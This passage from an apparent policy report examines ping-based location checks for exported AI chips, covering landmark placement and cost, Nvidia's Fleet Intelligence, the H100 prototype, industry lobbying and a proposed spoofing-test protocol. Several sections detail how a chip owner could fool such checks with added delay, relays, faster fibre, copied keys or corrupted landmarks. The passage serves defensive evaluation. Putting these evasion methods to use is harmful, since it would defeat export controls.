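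About 90% of the servers did not answer pings, so the researchers sent traffic through each server to a landmark instead. The measured time therefore included the delay between the researchers and the server, which they had to correct for. An AI chip that replies directly to the landmark avoids that correction, but its owner would have to let the messages through the data centre's firewall.

### Choosing landmarks when the host could be anywhere

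Contacting every available landmark is slow, and hundreds of simultaneous pings to a target may look like an attack. The 2018 study took a full day to collect data for each of the larger VPN services. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of landmarks that would give the same verdicts as the full set. They tested 559 VPN servers using 780 RIPE Atlas anchors, which are better connected and more reliable than the network's ordinary devices.

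For each server, they calculated how fast the signal would have had to travel to cover the distance from each landmark to the nearest border of the claimed country. They rejected the claim if this speed exceeded 153 km per millisecond for any landmark.

With 14 landmarks chosen at random, the verdicts matched those of the full set of 780 landmarks 90% of the time on average. Matching 95% of the time took 50 landmarks, and 97.5% took 180. Every mismatch was a claim that the full set rejected and the smaller set accepted, so using only 14 landmarks meant missing about 56 false claims that the full set caught.

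The best selection method started with 100 random landmarks, then added others from new networks and distant places. It completely matched the full set with 280 landmarks, or 36% of the total (the paper's abstract gives 32%). That number came from a single selection, and the researchers caution that another random start might miss an important landmark. Choosing landmarks from different cities or network operators worked much better than choosing from different countries, because one landmark is too few for a large country.

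These results measure agreement with the full set, not accuracy, because the servers' true locations were unknown. The test also wouldn't stop a smuggler. It rejects only replies that arrive too soon for the claimed country, so a server anywhere can pass by delaying all its replies enough. A check on AI chips has to test instead whether the reply arrived too soon to have come from the forbidden country.

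Cho's team needed hundreds of landmarks partly because a VPN server could be anywhere in the world. The owner of an AI chip can be required to register the chip's location, so the verifier can use just the nearest few landmarks and treat slow replies to all of them as a failure.

### When the landmark is in the wrong place

Volunteers run most RIPE Atlas devices and report the locations themselves, so some of the recorded positions are wrong. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), a study of databases that locate IP addresses, cites a finding that about 1.5% of the devices have a wrong recorded position, most often in regions with few devices, such as southern Africa. The study used about 10,500 devices, so at that rate roughly 160 positions would be wrong.

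To remove a bad landmark, Alpay and Alpay kept the largest group of mutually consistent measurements. This works when one device disagrees with 168 others, but it would work less well in a region with three landmarks, where errors are also more common.

Wrong landmark coordinates are most dangerous when the results they produce look possible. Suppose a landmark is recorded as being in Tokyo, but somebody has moved it to Shanghai. A smuggled chip in Shanghai would reply to it within a millisecond, so the verifier would conclude that the chip was in Tokyo. The verifier could make the same mistake about every chip near the landmark.

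A verifier can guard against this by having landmarks time each other. If a landmark listed as being in Tokyo replies to one in Shanghai in under a millisecond, at least one of the two positions is wrong. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) applied the same speed-of-light limits to more than 2.6 billion measurements from the first half of 2026 to check where four commercial databases placed over five million IP addresses. But a misplaced landmark can go undetected if it delays its replies to the others, so somebody should also inspect each site.

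### Where to put them

The distance from a landmark to the nearest forbidden border determines how large an area it can serve. Let *B* be that distance, *v* the top speed the verifier allows for, and *u* the speed at which an honest chip's signal covers the straight-line distance to the landmark. The honest chip can pass if its distance *s* from the landmark satisfies

*s* ≤ *B* × *u*/*v*

The earlier two-thirds rule applies to straight fibre, where *u* is 200 km per millisecond and *v* is 300, but ordinary traffic is slower. The table uses Weinberg and colleagues' example of 93.5 km per millisecond for *u* and ignores processing time, so its distances are only rough guides.

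| Landmark | Territory to rule out | Reach with a vacuum-speed limit | Reach with a fibre-speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | China, about 14,000 km away | 4,400 km | 6,500 km |
| Tokyo | China, 1,080 km away | 340 km | 500 km |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, about 100 km away | 31 km | 47 km |

One landmark in São Paulo could clear chips anywhere in Brazil. A landmark in Tokyo could clear chips in its own region but not in Osaka, about 400 km away, unless the connection was better than the one measured or the verifier accepted the risk of assuming that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre. For a chip in Gdansk, the landmark would have to be in or very near the city.

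Near a border, it also helps to put the landmark on the side of the chip away from the border. If the chip is 100 km from the border, a landmark directly behind it can be up to 45 km from the chip and still show that the chip is not across the border, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A landmark between the chip and the border needs a stricter time limit, so it has to be within about 24 km of the chip.

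Landmarks inside the forbidden country don't help with a nearness test. A quick reply would show that the chip is close to the landmark and therefore probably in that country, but a smuggler can delay the reply. IAPS notes that such landmarks would make position estimates more precise, but with a greater risk of tampering.

A landmark's network connections matter as well as its distance, because a badly connected landmark can be slow to reach even from across the street. The later IAPS proposal recommends direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. It would put the most landmarks in countries that import many chips and along sensitive borders, such as those between South and North Korea and between Taiwan and China. Before choosing a site, the verifier should time replies from data centres in the area and check that they can meet the limit.

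The landmarks that serve an area should be on separate networks as well as run by different organisations. Otherwise, one network failure or flood of traffic could take them all offline and make every honest chip in the area fail its location check at once.

IAPS suggests locking the servers in cages and configuring them to run only the landmark software. The later proposal would also have each landmark attest to its own software. Both the proposal and AI Frontiers suggest renting servers from cloud companies to save money, but an ordinary rental does not come with a locked cage, and it leaves the cloud company in control of the hardware that keeps the time.

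### How many landmarks, and at what cost

Published estimates of the number of landmarks differ by about a factor of ten, largely because they answer different questions.

| Source | Purpose | Landmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Ruling out restricted countries | Several dozen at most | Under $1 million for several years |
| Cho and colleagues | Checking which country VPN servers are in | 280 | Not given |
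| AI Frontiers | Good accuracy worldwide | Under 500 | Not given |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Checking exported chips | Not given | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

IAPS's figure is low because it counts only the landmarks needed to rule out that a chip is in a restricted country. It expects several landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or small region would need its own. IAPS describes this as an initial investigation and does not publish a list of sites.

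AI Frontiers' figure is for locating a chip accurately anywhere, and the article attributes it to earlier research without naming the source. It adds that a network aimed at countries with a high risk of smuggling could be smaller. The later IAPS proposal cites 80 landmarks for Europe, from VerLoc, and 450 for the United States, from BFT-PoLoc. But VerLoc chose its 80 from a much larger network as references for a single server, so 80 landmarks are not enough for a whole continent.

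IAPS gives "extremely tentative" estimates of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each landmark server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. For 50 servers, that comes to between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over the first three years, which roughly matches IAPS's total.

Avellar and Grunewald cite the same IAPS paper for their annual figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million, which is far more than several dozen landmarks would cost at that paper's per-server estimates. They do not explain the calculation. Their range matches the cost of 500 servers at $5,000 to $25,000 each, so they may have assumed a larger network and more expensive servers. At IAPS's rates, 500 servers would cost between $1 million and $3.25 million a year to run.

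A secure network would probably need more landmarks than IAPS suggests. If IAPS calculated its count using fibre speed, as it did in its worked example, switching to vacuum speed would cut each landmark's reach by a third and the area it serves by more than half. Forty landmarks would become 90 if chips were spread evenly, and covering every location with two independent landmarks would double that to 180. The number needed could be lower, because large data centres cluster around a few cities and many landmarks far from any border reach farther than they need to.

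At IAPS's rates, 180 landmarks would cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.2 million a year to run, excluding site inspections and staff to investigate failed checks. Even Avellar and Grunewald's upper figure of $12.5 million is only about the price of several hundred advanced AI chips.

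## What prototypes and deployed systems on AI chips have shown

None of the network timings so far came from an AI chip. For evidence from a chip, policy papers usually cite a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Since late 2026, they can also cite Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips. Both show that parts of a location check can be built, but there seems to be no published test of either against an attacker.

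### The H100 prototype

Transformer reports that a delay-based check worked in a demonstration on H100 chips. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) cites such a demonstration as a reason to pass the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the Act, writes that "working prototypes already exist". Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but "rudimentary".

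Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald name the people who built it or cite a write-up by them. Neither source gives measured delays or explains whether the H100 signed every timed message or only identified itself at the start. Neither mentions any attempt to fool the system.

The prototype is some evidence that an existing chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware. But the people running a demonstration want it to work, so its success is little evidence of how the check would perform when the chip's owner wants it to fail.

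The only technical detail Transformer gives is that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' code on machines Google chooses within a region. Transformer takes this as a sign that a verifier could save time and money by using existing infrastructure. That may be true far from any border, but near one the verifier would need to know exactly where the landmark is. If the machine were 50 km closer to the border than the verifier believed, a time limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would be a third of a millisecond too long, and a chip up to 50 km inside the forbidden country could pass.

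### How long does a chip take to sign?

Neither Nvidia's public pages on Fleet Intelligence nor the accounts of the H100 prototype give the time a GPU needs to sign a challenge. The LessWrong post's figure of under 1 ms is an assumption, and the 10 microseconds in the Texas A&M design is for a purpose-built encryption engine. The B200 machine's 0.79 ms reply came from the host, so it doesn't show how long the GPU would take to sign. If signing on the GPU had added 20 ms and the verifier hadn't subtracted any of it, the radius of the circle around the landmark would have grown from 79 km to about 2,080 km at fibre speed.

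How much this matters depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden border. For three possible signing times, the table shows how far an honest chip could be from the landmark and still pass. It assumes a time limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, with no allowance for signing, and ordinary traffic that covers 93.5 km per millisecond, as in the earlier examples.

| Landmark and territory to rule out | Longest safe RTT | Reach if signing takes 0.1 ms | Reach if it takes 5 ms | Reach if it takes 50 ms |
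|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, China | 93 ms | 4,400 km | 4,100 km | 2,000 km |
| Tokyo, China | 7.2 ms | 330 km | 100 km | none |
| Gdansk, Kaliningrad | 0.67 ms | 26 km | none | none |

With a signing time of 50 ms, the check would still work in much of Brazil, but every honest chip in Tokyo would fail it. Raising the delay limit to allow for signing would solve this only if signing always took about the same time. To show that its check works near borders, a vendor therefore has to publish the fastest signing time and how much signing times vary.

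Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service requests signed evidence once a day by default and at most every five minutes. Even a delay of several seconds would not matter at that rate, so Nvidia had little reason to make signing fast. If signing turns out to be slow, a location check would need to use a protected session key to answer the timed challenges instead.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures and signs

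Nvidia previewed the software in December 2025 as a tool for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips. The company stressed that the service was optional, that customers would install it themselves, and that its GPUs contained no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The software became generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

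The post announcing the general release, also from Nvidia, explains how it works:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on the host machine. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so outsiders can check what it collects.
2. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, errors and other data, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. The agent also asks each GPU for measurements that show whether its firmware and configuration are genuine. The GPU signs these with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
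4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

The agent can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 used in the well-known prototype is a Hopper chip, so it does not get a signed identity check in Nvidia's own service. For Hopper chips, the verifier has to trust what the host reports.

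Operators can also turn attestation off. Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists this as an ordinary setting, along with how often the agent sends its data (every minute by default). That makes sense in a tool that customers use for their own benefit, but export auditors would have to treat a missing signature as a failure. Otherwise, a smuggler could avoid the check by turning attestation off.

Daily signatures are probably frequent enough to catch smuggling, because shipping a server to another country and reinstalling it usually takes more than a day. The bigger problem is that Nvidia describes the signed evidence as covering the GPU's integrity, and does not mention a location or a network delay. A valid signature would therefore show that a genuine chip had answered, but not where it was.

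### Where the location comes from

In December 2025, Reuters reported that the software would use the time messages take to travel between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, which relays the report, this would locate a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

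Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a much simpler system. A newly enrolled machine appears with its "compute zone" unassigned, and the operator then chooses one, which can be a data centre, a state or a country. The dashboard shows the location the operator selected, which is useful for managing a fleet but cannot reveal whether an owner is lying.

The configuration page lists no setting for measuring delay or location. Nvidia could still run a delay-based check by timing the agent's connections from its own servers, which would require no setting on the customer's side. But the public documents do not show that any of the 100,000 GPUs undergo such a check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits.

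If the software works as Reuters described, it estimates a position, so an owner could shift the result by adding to the delays, as Abdou and colleagues did. The agent also runs on the host, so Nvidia's servers might be measuring the delay to the host while the GPU is elsewhere. The configuration page includes a setting for sending the agent's traffic through a web proxy, as many company networks require, and the measured delay might then cover only the trip to the proxy.

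It is also unclear how much of this information Nvidia can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Since the service runs on Nvidia's own servers, this probably means that the data sits in the customer's account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* page explains how customers can choose to share their data with another organisation. If audits work the same way, the owner under suspicion would install the software, label the locations and decide who sees the results.

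### From an optional tool to an audit requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The purpose is to verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

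Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the software requirement will start. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties a customer would face for ignoring it.

The figure of more than 100,000 GPUs comes from Nvidia. It is enough to show that the agent can run at scale on real data-centre hardware, but it is not very large for this purpose. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that about the same number of chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia says it developed the service partly from running its own fleet of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

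The total leaves out chips that do not run Fleet Intelligence, which may include those in a case that came to light on the day of the announcement. Servers with Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily does not report whether anyone had installed Fleet Intelligence on them, and the software was not generally available until months after the shipment. If nobody had installed it, then to notice that the servers were missing from its records, a verifier would need a separate list of every chip sold and who was supposed to have it.

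Nvidia's public pages describe no test in which an owner tries to fake a chip's location, and the press reports on the November announcement mention no independent test of this kind. A government agency or security firm may have run such a test privately. Researchers could examine the customer's side of the system without Nvidia's help because the agent's code is public, but they would need access to the service that estimates the location to test its estimates.

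### Google, Intel and AMD

Google may have the most experience of tracking AI chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips, and others, across its data centres for security, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the article doesn't explain how the tracking works.

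Even if the account is accurate, Google's situation is very different from an export check, because Google is both the verifier and the owner of the chips, the buildings and the network. It has to worry about theft and perhaps dishonest employees, but not about a data-centre operator who controls everything around the chip. Google's experience could help to show how often chips miss a check when their owners aren't trying to cheat, but it is little guide to what happens when owners want to hide their chips.

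Intel's Trust Authority service can attest a protected program on the CPU together with the Nvidia GPU it uses. The two processors exchange keys and set up an encrypted channel. The service checks the CPU's evidence itself and passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. This is useful groundwork for linking a CPU to its GPU, but it verifies identity, not location. Intel's description includes no landmark or timing, and an encrypted channel alone does not prove that the two processors are in the same place.

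There is even less information about AMD. Avellar and Grunewald name AMD and Nvidia as manufacturers that could issue the firmware update and set up landmarks, but they do not describe any AMD system that does this.

### The argument over readiness

The chip industry objected to the requirements in July 2025, before the March 2026 statement that called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology lobby group TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer, they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, and warned that the rules could cost too much without achieving their goals.

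The industry's trade associations want someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect, but they oppose the law that would lead to such a deployment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this demand a Catch-22. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

Representative Bill Foster's account of his private conversations with Nvidia also suggests that the company could track its chips. According to Infobae's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives in effect responded in technical discussions, "yes, of course we can do it". Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible. Nvidia avoided MIT Technology Review's questions in October and sent a statement describing the known diversion of chips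 as insignificant.

Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he has a reason to emphasise Nvidia's optimism, and the SIA is not neutral either. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct the association's lobbying as a longtime board member. An unnamed former SIA official told CBS News that the group ended up "echoing what Nvidia was saying". If so, the association's doubts came partly from Nvidia, which was confident in private.

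Estimates of the work involved are generally modest. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, compared with two to three years for the major changes to chip architecture that critics of the Act had warned about. It also attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, which is probably the source of Avellar and Grunewald's annual cost range. These figures come from supporters of location checks and do not show how much a vendor would have to spend to protect keys or move the timed reply out of the host's control.

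In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the three options in the bill: ping-based checks, site inspections and sworn statements from companies. CSET concluded that the ping-based option was the cheapest, according to Infobae, again relaying MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considered that option the hardest to evade, whereas a sworn statement is very easy to fake. Even if the ping-based check is the best of the three, it could still fail against a copied key.

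Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based verification as "high", the same as on-site inspections, and its maturity as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They acknowledge that smugglers could evade it, and argue that a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive. That is reasonable, but their case for feasibility relies on the H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work, and neither measures how expensive evasion would be.

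Supporters and critics mostly disagree about whether a vendor can build and deploy the check, and supporters have the better case on that question. Nvidia has put an agent on more than 100,000 GPUs, and its newer chips can sign evidence of their identity every day, so "potentially infeasible" now looks too pessimistic, at least where borders are far away. The check's security can still fairly be called untested, because the public evidence includes no trial in which someone with a real AI chip, a relay or an extracted key tried to pass the check from the wrong country.

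### What deployment figures can reveal

A large deployment can answer some questions better than any laboratory test, the most basic being what share of exported chips report regularly. Nvidia's figure is only a count, so to calculate that share, the company would have to publish how many chips it has exported to each country and how many of those are enrolled. It would also help to know how many are Hopper chips, which cannot use attestation in this service, and how many operators have turned attestation off.

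Deployment can also show how often honest chips fail. The cut-off in the Texas A&M simulation fails one honest reply in 1,000. If 100,000 chips were each checked once a day with that cut-off, about 100 honest chips would fail every day and need to be rechecked or investigated. On a real network, the failures would often come in groups, because the chips in a data centre share its internet connection. A year of records would show how large these groups are and whether a second check usually clears them.

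To calculate a false rejection rate, the vendor also needs to know which of the chips that failed the check were where they should have been. Nvidia's site visits could supply this if inspectors recorded which chips they found and compared the list with the check results. Without that comparison, a low number of alarms is weak evidence that the check works, because a check that passed every chip would raise no alarms either.

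The false acceptance rate is much harder to learn from a deployment, because when a smuggler fakes a chip's location, the system records an ordinary pass. A log of 100,000 passes would look the same whether all the chips were in place or 5,000 of them were in China behind proxies with copied keys. The cases that investigators discover give a minimum number of successful attacks, but nobody knows how many attacks the investigators missed.

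Random inspections can narrow this down. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random from those that had passed and found every one in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passing chips were missing. If 100,000 chips had passed, almost 1,000 could still be missing. The inspectors would also have to check that the chips were genuine, given the replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

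Even a perfect inspection record would not measure how well the check resists spoofing. If no customer had tried to cheat, inspectors would find every chip in place, however easy the check was to fool. The record would also omit chips that smugglers never enrolled. An evaluator can measure the false acceptance rate only by deliberately placing chips outside the permitted area and trying to make them pass.

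## How to design and score a spoofing test

No published protocol seems to exist for testing a location check on real AI chips against a full range of attacks, but researchers have worked out many of the parts. The test described here takes its relay trials from the simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues. Like the work of Abdou and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, it puts hosts at known places and has some of them send false information. IAPS lists most of the attacks. The fibre bench, the tester who holds a valid key and the scoring rules are proposals, and there is no public record of anyone combining them in a test of an AI chip.

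### Stating the claim

A test needs a claim that a result could disprove, such as "No chip more than 300 km from its permitted site passes." One chip that passes from 400 km away would disprove that claim, whereas "The system verifies a chip's location" is too vague to disprove.

To complete that claim, the evaluator also has to state how much the attacker can spend, whether the attacker has the chip's key, and what happens when a chip doesn't reply. The claim also needs a limit on false rejections, since a check that failed every chip would otherwise satisfy it. A fuller version might be that an owner with $1 million but no key can get a chip more than 300 km from its site through fewer than 1% of checks, while chips at their sites fail fewer than one check in 1,000.

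The evaluator can rule out some claims on paper. Suppose the landmark is *s* km from the permitted site, and its time limit passes any chip within *r* km of the landmark. A chip on the far side of the landmark could then be *r* + *s* km from the site, so with one landmark the claim requires

*r* + *s* ≤ 300

At the speed of light in a vacuum, the longest safe RTT is 2(300 − *s*)/300 ms. An honest chip whose traffic covers 93.5 km per millisecond, as in the earlier examples, needs 2*s*/93.5 ms plus its signing time. If signing were instant, the landmark could be up to about 71 km from the site and an honest chip would still pass. If signing takes 1 ms, the limit falls to about 36 km, and at 2 ms no honest chip could pass.

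Several landmarks around a site can narrow the location further, because the chip has to be inside all their circles. But suppose a vendor makes the 300 km claim with a single landmark 200 km away. An honest reply takes at least 2 ms over straight fibre, so the vendor must be assuming that signals travel at most at half the speed of light in fibre. The first attack to try would be using a faster line.

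The right distance also depends on the site. In Gdansk, a 300 km claim would be useless because Kaliningrad is only about 100 km away. The claim there should be that no chip in Kaliningrad passes.

### Choosing the sites

The evaluator needs to know where every test chip is without relying on the vendor's records or the check itself. An inspector should visit each site, watch the chip sign a fresh challenge, and record the site's coordinates and internet provider. The landmarks should be verified in the same way, because many public measurement devices have wrong positions on record.

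Evaluators should place some test chips on each side of a border. They usually can't send a controlled chip into a forbidden country, but they can use a border between two permitted ones. IAPS mentions Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km apart, as an example of cities close to a border. For the test, the verifier could treat Singapore as permitted and Malaysia as forbidden. The test would also use real network routes in a region smugglers already pass through.

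Seoul and Qingdao, another of IAPS's examples, are about 600 km apart, and the forbidden location, Qingdao, is actually in China. The evaluator could rent an ordinary server in Qingdao to measure how quickly traffic reaches a landmark in Seoul, then delay a real chip's replies by the measured difference. No controlled hardware would have to leave South Korea.

Most of the displaced chips should be near the claimed limit, unlike the distant decoys that Alpay and Alpay used. For a 300 km claim, reasonable distances would be 100, 200, 300, 400 and 600 km.

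### The fibre bench

The test can be run on a bench in one room, without using the internet. The evaluator connects the chip and its host to a landmark through spools of optical fibre and measures how the RTT changes as the fibre gets longer. A 100 km spool adds about 1 ms to the RTT if both the challenge and the reply travel its full length. If only one does, the spool imitates a relay of just 50 km.

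The first run should collect several thousand signed replies over a few metres of cable. At that distance, nearly all of the round-trip time is processing time, so the run measures the fastest signing time and how much signing time varies. Nvidia's public pages provide neither figure. The evaluator should then tune the host for speed and repeat the run, because an attacker would also tune it.

Next, the evaluator adds fibre in steps and plots the median RTT against fibre length. The line should rise by 1 ms for every 100 km. In the simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues, low-latency 5G stayed within 0.25 ms of this line up to 2,500 km, but the line for ordinary 5G was too flat. If the line on the bench is also too flat, the check can miss a longer relay than the timing-slack formula predicts.

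The position of the fibre also matters. The Texas A&M team added the delay on the chip's side of the radio link, so that the device still appeared normal to the base station. With an ordinary server, the evaluator should first put the spool between the landmark and the host, then move the chip to a second machine and put the spool between the two machines. If the RTT rises only in the first arrangement, the host is answering the timed messages without the chip.

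A bench test measures delay, and the distance that delay represents depends on the attacker's equipment. For example, 200 km of spooled fibre adds about the same delay as a 300 km radio link, so an evaluator can test with fibre and avoid the high cost of building the radio link. The evaluator still needs field sites, because a bench does not reproduce detours, congestion or badly connected data centres.

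### The test conditions

The tester should try each condition with chips at permitted sites and at several distances outside them. The last column shows which parts come from published work.

| Condition | What a sound nearness test should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Pass chips at their sites and fail chips beyond the claimed distance | Abdou and colleagues; Sheng and colleagues |
| Delay added to all landmarks | Never pass a chip because of the added delay | Attack from IAPS |
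| Delay added to some landmarks | Never pass a chip because of the added delay | Attack from IAPS |
| Relay | Fail every chip beyond the claimed distance, however good the relay | Rajaraman and colleagues, in simulation |
| Shortened path | Fail every chip beyond the claimed distance, even if signals travel at vacuum speed | Attack from IAPS; trial proposed here |
| Tester holds a valid key | Fail the tester's machine when it is too far away; timing alone will pass it beside the landmark | Proposed here |
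| Dishonest landmark | Keep to the claim with as many dishonest landmarks as the vendor says it can tolerate | Attack from IAPS; trial proposed here |

**Added delay.** If a nearness test passes a chip because of added delay, the timing code or the calibration probably contains a mistake. One trial should therefore add delay while the verifier is calibrating and remove it afterwards. A system that estimates positions needs a harder test, in which the tester tries to move the estimate to a chosen false location. The system should then report that it cannot locate the chip. IAPS cites 2010 experiments by Gill's team in which added delay could move an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

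The relay and shortened-path trials overlap, because a smuggler would want the relay to use the fastest line available, but they should be run separately. The relay trial can use ordinary internet connections to show what a cheap attack achieves, and the shortened-path trial should use private fibre or a spool that imitates a faster medium. Slow relay equipment would make the check seem harder to spoof than it is, so the evaluator should measure the delay the equipment adds and report it with the result.

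The vendor gives the tester a key made for the trial that the verifier accepts as a real chip's. The tester first installs the key on an ordinary server beside the landmark. Timing measurements cannot detect this substitution, so if the server passes, the timing check is not at fault. If the system rejects the server, the evaluator should find out which other safeguard detected it.

The tester then puts the key on the fastest signing hardware available and moves that machine away from the landmark. The machine may reply sooner than any GPU could, so the test shows the greatest distance that the timing slack could hide.

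An attacker would corrupt the most useful landmarks, so the tester should be able to choose which ones to corrupt. Sheng and colleagues instead assume that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. IAPS cites a study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved a location estimate by about 700 km. If a vendor says its check tolerates one dishonest landmark, the tester should try one and then two, to see whether the second triggers an alarm or causes the check to accept a false location.

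The tester should also try not replying at all, and the evaluator should record how long a chip can stay silent before someone investigates.

### False acceptance and distance

The false acceptance rate depends on how far the chip is from its claimed location, so the evaluator should report the rate at each distance. In Abdou and colleagues' experiment, CPV accepted 7.3% of all false claims, but only 3% of those made from more than 200 km away. If both figures come from the same settings, CPV accepted about 23% of the false claims made from closer in, which an evaluator who tested only distant hosts would have missed.

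From these rates, the evaluator can calculate the smallest displacement that the check reliably catches. A reasonable definition is the shortest distance beyond which the false acceptance rate stays below 1%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. This distance depends on how many checks the verifier makes. In the Texas A&M simulation, the rule that flags nine late replies in 1,000 caught shorter relays than a single check reliably could, but at 100 km it needed a median of 374 checks.

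Running 374 checks would take more than a year at one a day, or about 31 hours at one every five minutes. A vendor that claims to catch a 100 km displacement should also state how long detection takes. The simulation caught all 20 chips at that distance, but with a sample of 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The evaluator should record whether anyone noticed each successful attack. A displaced chip that passes the location check but triggers an investigation the next day is a much smaller success for a smuggler than one that passes unnoticed.

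### False rejection over several weeks

Honest chips need testing for weeks, because network problems come and go. Abdou and colleagues spread their experiment over a month and ran it at different times of day. A chip checked every five minutes would go through 8,064 checks in four weeks, and if it failed one in 1,000, it would fail about eight times.

The false alarm rate depends on whether those failures cluster. If each honest check has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the nine-in-1,000 rule should raise a false alarm in only about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks. The honest chips in the simulation were consistent with this, and none had more than four late replies. On a real network with checks every five minutes, an hour of congestion could delay 12 replies in a row, enough to flag an honest chip.

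The evaluator should report the failure rate at the worst site as well as the average, and how long each run of failures lasted. A 0.1% failure rate may be tolerable if a second check usually clears the chip, but much less so if the same data centre failed for a whole day and the chips there needed a pass to keep running.

### What the attack costs

A smuggler would gain little from an attack that costs $10 million to hide one chip. IAPS estimates that leasing a strand of dark fibre costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. It calls these gross estimates and notes that an attacker who already leases a line could add this traffic for almost nothing.

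One leased line could serve many chips. If 1,000 chips shared it, the lease would cost between about $8 and $117 per chip per month, which is very little for hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars. Extracting keys, by contrast, may add a cost for every chip. The evaluator should list the fixed cost separately from the cost of each extra chip, and include the tester's working time.

It would also help to run the test at several budgets, matched to IAPS's three classes of adversary, to find the smallest budget at which displaced chips regularly pass. A system that resists a tester with $10,000 may still be worth deploying, but the vendor shouldn't present it as secure against a government.

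### How one accuracy figure hides the trade-off

A stricter cut-off catches more displaced chips but also fails more correctly located ones. An overall accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it depends on the proportion of displaced chips in the test.

The BFT-PoLoc results of Sheng and colleagues with 450 landmarks are a worked example. The second-to-last column shows the accuracy in their experiment, which had 450 honest devices and 206 false claimants. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if only one chip in 100 were displaced.

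| Greatest uncertainty allowed | False rejection | False acceptance | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with 1% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 55% | 0% | 62% | 46% |
| 1,000 km | 5% | 0% | 97% | 95% |
| 1,500 km | 2% | 10% | 95% | 98% |

In the experiment, the 1,000 km limit looks slightly better than the 1,500 km limit. If 1% of chips were displaced, which is probably closer to what a verifier would face in many countries, the 1,500 km limit would look better, even though it passes a tenth of the displaced chips. A check that passed every chip would score higher than either, at 99%.

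The 100 km row has the same false acceptance rate as the 1,000 km row only because none of the false claimants had an uncertainty below 1,000 km. Devices just across a border might have passed the 1,000 km limit and failed the 100 km one. The tighter limit fails half of the honest devices, but it could also catch false claims that this test didn't include.

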